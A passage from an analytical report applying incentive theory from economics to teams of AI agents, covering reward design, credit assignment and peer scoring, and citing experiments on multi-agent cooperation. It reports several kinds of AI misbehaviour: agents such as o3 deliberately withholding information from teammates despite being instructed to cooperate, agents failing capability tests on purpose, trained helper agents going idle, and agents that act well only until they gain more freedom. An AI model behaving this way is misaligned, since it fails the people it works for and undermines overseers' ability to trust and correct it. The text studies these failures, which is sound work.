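No other way of dividing the output solves this. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full proof. Suppose output falls a small amount *ε* below its best level. Any of the four agents could have caused the drop, and whoever did saved about *ε* in effort. To deter all four, the rule must cut each agent's pay by at least about *ε*, or 4*ε* in total. But a rule that always pays out exactly what the team produces can cut total pay by only *ε*.

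The solution is for someone outside the team to keep part of the output. For example, an owner could pay each agent 0.6 if output reaches 4, and nothing otherwise. If the other three do their part, the fourth spends 0.5 on effort to earn 0.6. Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships that share out all their output. However, this bonus rule has a second equilibrium in which nobody works, since an agent acting alone would need an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to earn its 0.6.

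An owner of AI agents has the simpler option of crediting every agent with the whole output, because the rewards it gives can be numbers instead of money.

| Rule | Effort per agent | Output | Surplus | Total credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.25 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0.6 each if output reaches 4 | 1, or 0 in the bad equilibrium | 4 or 0 | 2 or 0 | 2.4 or 0 |
| Whole output to every agent | 1 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

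With full credit, each agent does best by choosing an effort of 1 whatever the others do, so the bad equilibrium disappears. An employer could not afford to pay credits of 16 as wages for an output of 4, but the credits cost nothing when they are only training scores.

Holmstrom's free-rider problem arises only if effort makes the agent worse off. Software doesn't get tired, so the owner has to introduce that disadvantage, for instance by lowering each agent's score for the tokens it uses. An owner that does this and also splits the credit among the agents has created the problem itself.

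Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmstrom's remedy does not generally work for workers who dislike risk. This is less of a concern for agents trained on the score, because reinforcement learning usually optimises for average reward, but an agent that only reads its target in a prompt may treat risk differently.

Full credit also makes it harder for training to pick out what each agent did well. If the four agents' outputs vary independently and by the same amount, three-quarters of the variation in the shared score each agent receives comes from the other three. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) notes a similar weakness in profit-sharing, which rewards good and bad performers alike. An owner may therefore have good reason to keep separate scores, if it can design them so that they don't set the agents against each other.

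### Honest requests for a shared resource

Groves looked for such scores in a company whose units affect one another only through head office's decisions. Each manager knows things about their unit that head office doesn't, and can gain by misreporting them.

Suppose a pricing agent and a fraud agent could both use the same computing slot, which is worth 10 to the pricing agent and 7 to the fraud agent. The owner gives the slot to whichever agent reports the higher value. If the owner scores each agent on its own output, the fraud agent can raise its score by reporting 12. Under Groves's rule, an agent's score is the value it actually obtains plus the value the other agent reports for its own allocation.

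| Fraud agent's claim | Who gets the slot | Fraud agent's score on own output | Its score under Groves's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (true) | Pricing agent | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| 12 (false) | Fraud agent | 7 | 7 + 0 = 7 |

The same rule works for more agents and more complicated decisions. Let *v*ᵢ(*d*) be the value to agent *i* of decision *d*, and *r*ⱼ(*d*) the value that agent *j* reports. Agent *i*'s score is

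*v*ᵢ(*d*) + Σ *r*ⱼ(*d*), summed over all the other agents.

The owner picks the decision with the highest total of reported values. If agent *i* reports truthfully, that total equals agent *i*'s score, so the owner's choice maximises that score and agent *i* cannot raise it by lying.

When both agents are honest, their scores add up to 20 for a slot worth 10. An employer paying in money could pay less by subtracting from each score an amount that doesn't depend on that agent's own report. Subtracting 10 from the fraud agent's score gives it 0 for the truth and −3 for the lie. *Incentive-based Decentralization* states the general principle as charging each party for the loss its choice causes everyone else, or paying it what others gain. An owner of AI agents can skip the subtraction, since its scores aren't money. Groves remarked that his payments could be "success indicators", which need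 not add up to any particular share of the output.

His other premises are harder to meet. In his model, each unit receives its own profit directly. An AI agent has no such income, so the owner has to measure what the fraud agent achieved with the slot. If the owner instead accepts the agent's own estimate, the agent can claim 12 and receive credit for 12, which is more than the 10 it gets for honesty. Groves also assumes that one unit's observations carry no information about another unit's circumstances, which is doubtful for agents that read the same data. And the agents must not help each other cheat. The pricing agent could claim that the slot is worth 1,000, which would raise the fraud agent's score to 1,000 without lowering its own.

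If the owner can measure both agents' results, it doesn't need to include reports in the scores. It can score both agents on the combined result, like the insurance group that had one loss assessor to allocate.

### Prices between departments

Groves interpreted his scores as prices that head office charges for the resources it hands out. Many companies also let one division charge another for its product. Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956) concludes that the division should charge the market price if the product has a competitive outside market. If there is no outside market, the price should equal the supplying division's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) at the best level of output.

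Suppose a document agent reads files for a claims agent. The cost of reading another batch rises as the queue fills and equals the number of batches already read. The value of another batch to the claims agent starts at 12 and falls by 1 with each batch read.

| Price per batch | Batches read | Document agent's gain | Claims agent's gain | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | −72 | 72 | 0 |
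| 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| 8 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 32 |

The company does best at a price of 6, where marginal cost equals marginal value. If the document agent sets the price to maximise its own gain, it charges 8 and the company loses 4. A free service is even worse, because the claims agent keeps requesting batches until another one is worth nothing, and the cost of reading them cancels out the whole benefit. Anthropic's agents, which made 2.4 million requests for job slots in one run, also had no price to discourage them.

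Transfer prices suit some kinds of agent work better than others. A company that rents its models pays a listed price per token, so it can charge its agents the same price for computing. But it has no market price for an hour of its fraud agent's time, and if it asks the agent what that hour costs, the agent has a reason to exaggerate. A price affects an agent's behaviour only if the charge counts towards the agent's score or a limit that the agent respects.

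### What the target leaves out

A target usually covers only part of a job. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that a strong reward for work the employer can measure may draw effort away from work the employer can't measure.

Suppose a claims agent has eight minutes per file to divide between processing the claim and looking for unusual details that might matter later. The owner can measure the processing but not the search. If the agent spends *s* minutes processing and *t* minutes searching, the file is worth √*s* + √*t* to the owner. Four minutes on each gives a value of 4. An agent scored only on processing spends all eight minutes there, and the value falls to 2.83. Raising the reward for processing does not help, because the agent still gets no reward for searching.

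Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis can favour a flat wage in such cases, because employees will do some of the unmeasured work anyway if nothing pulls them away from it. That premise may suit language models well, since developers train them to be helpful before any customer gives them a target. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, describes a similar assumption in a school of control theory that began in the Soviet Union in 1969. Under its "benevolence hypothesis", an agent indifferent between two actions chooses the one better for the principal. An owner might therefore do better with the instruction "handle this file carefully" than with a speed score. This approach would rely on a disposition that the developer gave the model, and further training on speed could weaken that disposition.

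Another of their remedies is to put measurable and unmeasurable work into separate jobs. This is expensive with employees but cheap with AI agents, because the owner can start a second agent that only looks for unusual details. The owner can also allow more than eight minutes, so the two kinds of work no longer compete for time. But if the second agent gets its own target, such as the number of suspicious files it finds, it may hold up claims the first agent is trying to finish, much as the retailer's agents did.

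### Motivation or competence

Researchers disagree about how far this theory applies to AI. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that it applies whenever a supervisor delegates to agents that know things it doesn't and have goals that differ from its own. The supervisor can be a person or another language model. They call the gap between the result the supervisor wanted and the one it gets "agency loss".

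A supervising model can't see everything about the agents it oversees. Their contexts contain material it has never read, their internal calculations are hard to interpret, and their explanations may not match the reasoning behind their actions. The supervisor could ask for every document and intermediate step, but these might not fit in its context, and reading them all would defeat the purpose of delegating.

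Economists distinguish two problems that can follow. Moral hazard involves hidden actions, as when an employee slacks off unobserved. Adverse selection involves hidden characteristics, as when a seller passes off a bad used car as a good one. Rauba and colleagues apply moral hazard to an agent that secretly works against its supervisor now, and adverse selection to one that behaves well until it has earned more freedom.

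Rauba and colleagues show how incentives can help with the example of a gold miner whose effort the employer can't see. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one-third to two-thirds, and otherwise the mine yields $500. On a fixed wage the miner slacks off, and the employer expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for a large find makes hard work worthwhile and raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433. They propose studying audits, reputations, contests and internal prediction markets for AI agents, but don't test any of these on language models.

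Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, had already questioned whether the miner's bonus has an equivalent for AI. Pay motivates people because they want money, but an AI agent may not care about money. A developer might be able to build in some self-interest, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation. A bonus would not help a customer-service agent that tries to state company policy correctly but gets it wrong in an unfamiliar case.

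Rauba and colleagues reply to a related objection, that even people don't behave like the rational actors in economic models. They think the models may fit AI agents better than they fit people, because developers explicitly train the agents to optimise an objective. But an agent in use may not pursue the objective it was trained on, which weakens this argument.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, offer a more cautious defence. They read an AI system's preferences either literally, as whatever its training rewarded, or loosely, as shorthand for consistent choices, with no claim about its inner states. They also expect competition to favour systems that choose consistently. They accept that a model's measured preferences can change with the prompt, so their results would apply to an agent with a particular prompt.

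Both sides are right about different failures. The retailer's stock agent can split its orders simply by pursuing its target competently, without any wish for money or survival. But no scoring rule will fix a participant that misses a fact in its own documents. An owner can often tell which kind of failure it has by giving all the agents the same score and running the task again. If the failure disappears, the targets probably caused it. In one experiment, a small bonus for sharing restored cooperation, which is some evidence that rewards can change language models' behaviour.

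### When the owner doesn't know what its agents want

Most of the results for firms assume that the owner knows what its agents are trying to achieve. Bergemann and colleagues instead model an owner that knows neither an agent's preferences nor its abilities, and has to design rewards that make the agent report honestly and act as instructed.

In the model, an agent can hide an ability, for example by failing a coding test on purpose, but it can't fake one, which helps the owner. Whether tests are useful depends on how ability relates to bias. In a simple version where more capable agents are also less biased, the owner can use test results to set each agent's permissions as well as if it knew everything about the agent. If more capable agents are more biased, testing doesn't help, and the owner should give every agent the same permissions.

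With several agents, the owner can use one agent's report to check another's. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate this "peer scoring" with an example that can easily be adapted to insurance. Two agents inspect every claim, and half of the claims are valid. Neither agent finds a fault in a valid claim, but exactly one finds a fault in an invalid claim, and each is equally likely to be the one. The owner wants to pay only the valid claims, but both agents prefer every claim to be paid, so an agent that finds a fault has an incentive to hide it.

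Each agent's finding affects what it expects the other to report. An agent that finds a fault knows that the other has found none. An agent that finds none puts the chance that the other has also found none at two-thirds. The owner can therefore treat each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and score it for accuracy:

| Agent's report | Score if the other reports no fault | Score if the other reports a fault |
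|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that has found a fault gets a reward of 1 for reporting it and 0.78 for hiding it. An agent that has found no fault expects 0.56 for reporting honestly and 0.33 for inventing one. The rest of the reward cancels each agent's private gain from payment and imposes an unlimited penalty for disobeying the final decision. The owner can then pay exactly the valid claims without inspecting any of them.

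This works for any number of agents and any set of instructions they can carry out, but it needs strong assumptions. The owner must know what an agent with each possible finding and preference would believe about the others, and no two of these beliefs may be the same. Rewards must also be free and unlimited. The assumption about rewards suits training scores better than wages, although no real training process can impose an infinite penalty. The assumption about beliefs is harder to justify. Hadfield and Koh point out that few studies have tested whether AI systems hold stable beliefs, including beliefs about what others believe.

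Honesty isn't the only equilibrium in the claims example, either. Suppose one agent always reports a fault and the other never does, whatever they find. Their scores are 1 and 0.11, and neither can raise its score by changing only its own report. The owner then pays no claims. Bergemann and colleagues leave designing rules that prevent such outcomes to future work.

A version that needs less knowledge has some experimental support. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in which a separate expert model estimated how likely one model's answer was, given another's. Training on answers ranked by these estimates recovered most of the accuracy that models had lost when researchers trained them to deceive.

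Their other method, "coupled rewards", makes each agent's reward depend on how far its action is from the other's. Suppose two agents estimate storm damage that is really 100. Both can see the true figure, but a generous agent prefers to report 10 too much and a strict agent 20 too little. Each loses the square of the distance between its estimate and its preferred figure. The owner doesn't know the damage or the size of either bias, only that the strict agent's bias is always twice the generous agent's and in the opposite direction.

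| Reward | Generous agent's estimate | Strict agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 80 |
| The same very large penalty on both for disagreeing | About 95 | About 95 |
| Coupled rewards | 101.5 | 98.5 |

Penalising both agents equally for the gap between their estimates makes them agree, but on a figure halfway between the two they prefer. The coupled rewards in the table instead subtract 2.83 times the square of that gap from the generous agent's score and 6.17 times the square from the strict agent's. The strict agent faces the larger penalty because it has the larger bias. The owner knows how the biases are related, so can also work out their sizes from the gap.

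In general, let *θ* be the true figure and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the two biases. The agents' estimates are then

*θ* − *η*(*b*₂ − *b*₁)/2 and *θ* + *η*(*b*₂ − *b*₁)/2,

where *η* is a number that the owner chooses. It is 0.1 in the table, and a smaller value brings both estimates closer to the truth.

The method covers a single decision, whereas the retailer's agents reacted to each other's moves over a long period. It also requires the owner to know exactly how the agents' biases are related, and the proof requires the biases to point in opposite directions. Bergemann and colleagues call it an open problem how best to couple rewards when the relationship is unknown. Agents built on the same model may well have biases that point in the same direction. If both prefer to report 10 too much, both report 110, the penalty for disagreement never applies, and the owner sees nothing wrong.

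## Agents that do not act on the common objective

An owner can give every agent the same objective, and some may still not act on it. The economics of firms explains why workers withhold help when they would lose something by giving it. Some language-model agents withhold help even when they would lose nothing and have been instructed to help.

### Ten copies of one model

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a simulated company of ten agents, all running on the same model. The researchers divided 100 pieces of company information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales, among the agents. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. The agents took turns for 20 rounds. On its turn, an agent could request or send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. A public directory showed which agents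 held each piece.

Every agent's prompt contained instructions to cooperate with the others and maximise total revenue, *W* = *R*₁ + … + *R*₁₀, where *R*ᵢ is agent *i*'s revenue. Each completed task added $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submitted it. An agent that shared a piece kept its copy. Neither sharing nor withholding a piece changed the agent's own revenue, but withholding could lower *W*.

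The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Each task then takes two rounds, so ten agents working on two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204, because copies of the pieces spread over time and later tasks needed fewer requests.

Over five runs per model, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 161 tasks, or 79% of that ceiling. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, while the more capable o3 reached 17%. Across all eight models, general ability had no clear relation to performance on this test, though eight models are too few to rule one out. With 20 agents, o3 reached 18% of a ceiling of 400, and with 30 rounds it reached 25% of a ceiling of 314.

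Agents can stall most of the work even when they withhold only part of what others request. The o3 agents answered about 60% of requests. If an agent needs four pieces from others and each request has an independent 60% chance of success, all four arrive on the first attempt only 13% of the time.

### Unwilling or unable

An agent might fail to help because it is unwilling or unable. To distinguish these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software requested every missing piece, and the agents only had to answer requests and submit tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to make requests and submit tasks. The table shows the results as percentages of the ceiling.

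| Model | No automation | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

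Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking for what it needed. The o3 agents did almost perfectly when software answered their requests, so they understood the tasks, but they did badly when they had to answer requests themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly because they did not cooperate.

This is convincing for o3 but less so for o3-mini. Without automation, the o3-mini agents answered 95% of requests, and automating the requests cut their output by two-thirds. Unwillingness alone doesn't explain why extra requests would make a team do worse. The condition without automation also measures more than sharing, because the o3 agents in it submitted only 43% of the tasks for which they held every piece. They submitted all such tasks when software answered their requests, so they may have lost track of their own work among the incoming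 messages.

### What the agents wrote about their plans

The prompt required each agent to explain its strategy every round in a field called "private thoughts", which the other agents couldn't see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes and 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip". Words from trade and negotiation appeared 27 times per thousand words in o3's notes and less than once in Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although the simulation had no market.

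For o3-mini, the share was only 0.1%, even though its runs in this sample averaged just 27 completed tasks. This is further reason to doubt that its agents withheld on purpose. A phrase search can miss intentions that an agent words differently, and a written explanation may not reflect what caused the action. For o3, however, the notes, the unanswered requests and the automated conditions all suggest that agents withheld on purpose.

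### Three cheap remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three small changes. The first added a three-step procedure to the prompt: request everything you need, send what others request, and submit at once. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it truthfully shared. The third hid the other agents' revenues, public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table gives the average number of tasks completed, out of about 204.

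| Model | Original prompt | Procedure | Bonus | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but that output was still only half the ceiling. Yadav and colleagues call the bonus small because it is a tenth of a task's value, but a task that needs four pieces from other agents can generate $4,000 in bonuses.

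They also conclude that procedures help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that lack willingness. The table only partly supports this, because GPT-5-mini, which they consider unwilling, gained more from the procedure than from the bonus. An agent that withholds may not have worked out that "cooperate" means "send what others request", and an owner can easily explain that in the prompt. An even simpler remedy is to choose another model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the original prompt than o3 did with any of the three changes.

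All eight models date from 2025. Their developers have since released newer ones, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with them. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports a different test of some newer models, in which agents needed one another's intermediate results but didn't know that other agents existed. They had access to a store that the prompt described as a convenience for their own use. Claude Haiku 4.5 always left its result there, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50 trials, and Gemini 3.7 Flash never did in 100. When the prompt lacked a generic workflow instruction, three-quarters of the GPT-6 Astra agents that found the store empty never added their own result. Because the agents didn't know they had partners, these results don't show whether they were willing to help, but they do show that newer models still differ widely in habits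 that teams depend on.

### How a shared reward can teach an agent to do nothing

An owner that trains its own agents can reward them directly for the common objective, but this may produce a different kind of failure, because it is hard to tell from a shared score how much any one agent contributed. Working out each agent's contribution is called credit assignment. According to *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020), lazy agents receive more reward than they have earned and so have little reason to improve, while diligent agents can receive low rewards for good actions because other agents spoiled the result.

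Suppose a solver agent answers 80% of questions correctly by itself, and an untrained helper's suggestions lower that to 75%. Training then favours a silent helper. Once the helper is silent, the solver learns to work without it, and the helper gets no practice at making suggestions. The pair can stay at 80% even if a skilled helper would have raised the rate to 90%.

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied systems in which several agents propose an output and the system uses one of them. They proved that a shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but that the signal is noisy because each agent's update also reflects every other agent's luck. Rewarding only the agent whose output is used creates a bias, because agents then learn to get their own outputs selected over those of better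 agents.

A shared reward becomes a noisier signal of each agent's own effect as the team grows. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes an early simulation in which agents repeatedly chose which night of the week to visit a bar. When every night counted equally, agents with a shared reward took 6,500 simulated weeks to learn the best pattern, more than 30 times as long as agents whose rewards reflected their own effect on the result.

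### The difference reward

The difference reward isolates an agent's own effect. It is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if this agent's action had been replaced by a default, such as doing nothing. Let *G*(*a*) be the team's result when the agents take the joint action *a*, and let *c*ᵢ be agent *i*'s default action. Then

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*a*) − *G*(*a* with agent *i*'s action replaced by *c*ᵢ).

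Suppose three agents settle claims, and the team's result is the number of claims settled correctly. The first agent settles six and the second settles four others. The table shows what happens under different actions by the third agent, whose default is to do nothing.

| Third agent's action | Team result, and shared reward for each agent | First agent's difference reward | Second agent's | Third agent's |
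|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Settles three new claims | 13 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Spoils two of the first agent's claims | 8 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Repeats the second agent's four claims | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With the shared reward, an idle third agent gets 10, the same as the agent that settled six claims. With the difference reward, the idle agent gets 0, and an agent that does damage gets a negative score.

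*Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives this design two aims, which are to keep each agent's reward aligned with the team's result and to reduce the other agents' influence on that reward. The rewards are aligned because the second term of the formula doesn't depend on what agent *i* does, so any change in its action that raises *D*ᵢ by 3 also raises *G* by 3. Groves's rule can subtract an amount from a score without affecting honesty for the same reason. Unlike separate targets, difference rewards therefore don't set the agents against one another.

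The last row of the table shows a limitation. The second and third agents each get zero because the team would lose nothing without either one, but it would lose four claims if the owner removed both. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. These two agents would then get 2 each. But this can weaken the alignment between an agent's reward and the team's result. If the third agent settled one new claim instead of repeating four, the team's result would rise from 10 to 11, but the agent's Shapley value would fall from 2 to 1. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which uses Shapley values to train a planner and its workers, also includes a reward for the accuracy of the final result.

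Both methods require the owner to find out what would have happened without an agent. In a team of language models, the owner usually has to rerun part of the task, because later agents would have been reacting to a different message. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) proposes restarting from a recorded point in the conversation with an alternative message and letting the team finish. An organisation that owns every agent can do this because it controls all the models and records. It must still pay for the extra runs, and exact Shapley values for 100 agents would involve 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups.

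### Idle agents in language-model teams

Language model agents have become idle when trained together. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined ReMA, a method in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and another carries out the reasoning. Both agents used the same model with different prompts, and both received credit for the final answer. The reasoning agent began returning blanks or copying the planner.

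The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much the next output changed. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero. Accuracy on the MATH500 test was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

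Part of the cause was that the training formula divided each conversation's learning signal by its number of turns. Each turn had a weight of one-half in a successful two-turn conversation, but only one-quarter in an equally successful four-turn conversation. Training therefore favoured short conversations, and conversations with blank replies tended to be short. Zhang and colleagues removed the division, added a reward for influence on later steps, and trained the reasoning agent to restart when earlier work had misled it. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.4% across seven mathematics tests. A single agent trained alone averaged 55.1% and the original pair averaged 52.0%, so the idle partner had lowered the score.

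*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied a difference reward to a similar pair. The solver answered each question both with and without the thinker's help, and the thinker got no credit when the solver was right without it. With one training algorithm, this raised MATH500 accuracy by 1 to 2.2 points over a shared reward for all four models tested. On a smaller competition test, one model gained 15 points and another lost 12.5. The method also used more computation than the shared reward, so its advantage is uncertain.

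A more direct approach is to reward each useful message. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, trained agents to pick the best option from a table of ratings when each could see only part of it. A message earned credit for raising the probability that its recipients should assign to the right option. Doubling that probability for two recipients, from a quarter to a half, was worth two bits. Repeating a known rating earned nothing, and inventing one was penalised. Training increased the sharing of private facts and improved results on seven other collaboration tasks for all three small models tested. The method needs a training task in which software can check every fact. An owner can build such a task for practice, but real work rarely allows this kind of checking.

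### A shared reward that worked

Agents that share a reward do not always become idle. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Every agent received the same credit for the team's result, with no estimate of individual contributions. Even so, the share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% towards 60%. After training, the largest team beat a single agent on 12 of 16 tests and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16.

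Several features of the training probably helped. The model learned from at least 200 tasks at a time, with 16 attempts at each, which averages out some of the noise. A deadline made parallel work worthwhile, and a penalty discouraged the chief executive from hiring too few specialists. Zarov and colleagues didn't train a version with individual credit, which might have done even better.

The training also did not produce a general tendency to cooperate. In a public goods game, where players choose how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, average contributions peaked at 81% halfway through training, fell to 31%, and ended at about half. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. In another game, a hunt succeeded only if six of eight players joined, while those who stayed out received a smaller guaranteed payoff. The share who joined fell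 from 98% to 56%. The agents mostly explained this as caution about what others would do, and they did not mention self-interest more often.

### Habit, ambiguity or preference

Yadav and colleagues didn't train their agents together, so a shared reward can't have made them idle. At least three other things could explain why o3 withheld information.

One possible explanation is that o3 had learned competitive habits. Text about companies contains a lot of bargaining, and a simulated company with revenue figures may prompt a model to imitate it. The language in o3's notes supports this. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation in public goods games, while conventional models did better. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons at length, and it shared almost everything, so any such habit must depend on the details of a model's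 training.

Another possible explanation is that the prompt was ambiguous. It told agents to maximise total revenue but displayed a "Revenue Board" that listed each agent's revenue separately and marked the reader's own line. The agents received no money or training reward, so their individual payoffs existed only as figures in the prompt. The example prompt in the paper also calls sending information a "transfer" and doesn't say that the sender keeps a copy. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", which makes sense only if sending a piece means losing it. However, the agent could have noticed that the pieces it sent stayed on its list.

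Other experiments suggest that models respond to incidental features of a prompt. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a game where a group can lose money if it misses a savings target. Most models contributed roughly an equal share even when there was no risk of loss, but the paper warns that stating a target and a number of rounds may itself suggest such a split. Still, ambiguity can't fully explain o3's results. Hiding the revenue board and other information raised its output only from 34 tasks to 42, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with the same prompt.

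The third explanation is that o3 has a stable preference for its own success over the team's. If so, it should withhold in many settings, however the prompt is worded. But its output nearly doubled when the prompt spelled out the procedure, even though the payoffs stayed the same, which counts against a strong preference of this kind. The Avalon model's contributions also depended heavily on whether players could punish one another, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both results come from other models, however, so they are weak evidence about o3.

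The evidence seems to fit best with a bargaining habit that certain cues trigger. A better test would show each agent only the team's total revenue and state plainly that senders keep their copies. Yadav and colleagues did not try that combination. If o3 still withheld information, a stable preference would become more plausible. An owner can run the same test on its own agents before paying for retraining, because it only requires changing the prompt.

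## Errors that spread and checkers that share them

Even if every agent in a system is willing to help, one mistake can spoil the result, because each agent works from what earlier agents produced. An owner can add agents to check the others' work, but checkers that run on the same model or read the same notes may miss the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a single failure spoils the task. If failures are independent, the task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A check after each step that catches and repairs half of the mistakes raises the success rate to 78%, and one that repairs four-fifths of them raises it to 90%.

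In practice, failures aren't independent. If the same difficult cases defeat every step and the rest go through cleanly, up to 95% of tasks could succeed. But an early mistake can make every later step harder. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on language-model agents, found that failures compound non-linearly as tasks get longer, and that agents that can do each part of a task don't reliably complete the whole.

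### Fourteen ways to fail

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six experts read 150 records of agent teams at work, drawn from five systems, and listed the types of failure they saw. Three annotators then labelled 15 records, refining the definitions until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's model o1, whose labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77, then labelled the full collection of 1,642 records from seven systems.

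| Category | Failure types, with their share of all failures | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier context (2.8%), stepping outside a role (1.5%) | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%), restarting a conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) | 32% |
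| Verification | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 24% |

These systems resemble the ones an owner would build for itself. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in them share an orchestrator and a workspace. Withheld information is the rarest type of failure in these systems, although it did a lot of damage in Yadav and colleagues' simulated company.

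The shares don't show how many failures teamwork causes, because a lone agent can also repeat steps or misread a task. They also don't show which failures matter most, since Cemri and colleagues found faulty checks in many runs that succeeded anyway. Most of the records come from models that developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may have a different mix of faults. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove all 14 types of failure, because some come from the way people organise the agents.

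### Checking against the original task

One of the seven systems, ChatDev, imitates a software company. When asked for a chess program, it produced one that passed its reviews but had bugs when it ran. The reviews covered matters such as whether the code compiled, but did not include testing the program against the rules of chess.

Cemri and colleagues tried two remedies on 32 programming tasks, of which the original ChatDev completed eight. It completed 11 with clearer role descriptions, which among other things stopped junior agents from ending discussions early. It completed 13 with a redesigned workflow that sent work back for revision until the chief technology officer's agent confirmed that it satisfied every review. In their main text, Cemri and colleagues credit the gain from the redesign to a check against the overall objective, but the redesign also gave the agents more rounds of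 work, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Some of the five-task gain could also be due to chance.

A separate verifier isn't always necessary. In a system for mathematics problems, adding a verification section to the prompt raised accuracy by about five percentage points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised it by 4.6 points with GPT-4o, but by less than one point with GPT-4.

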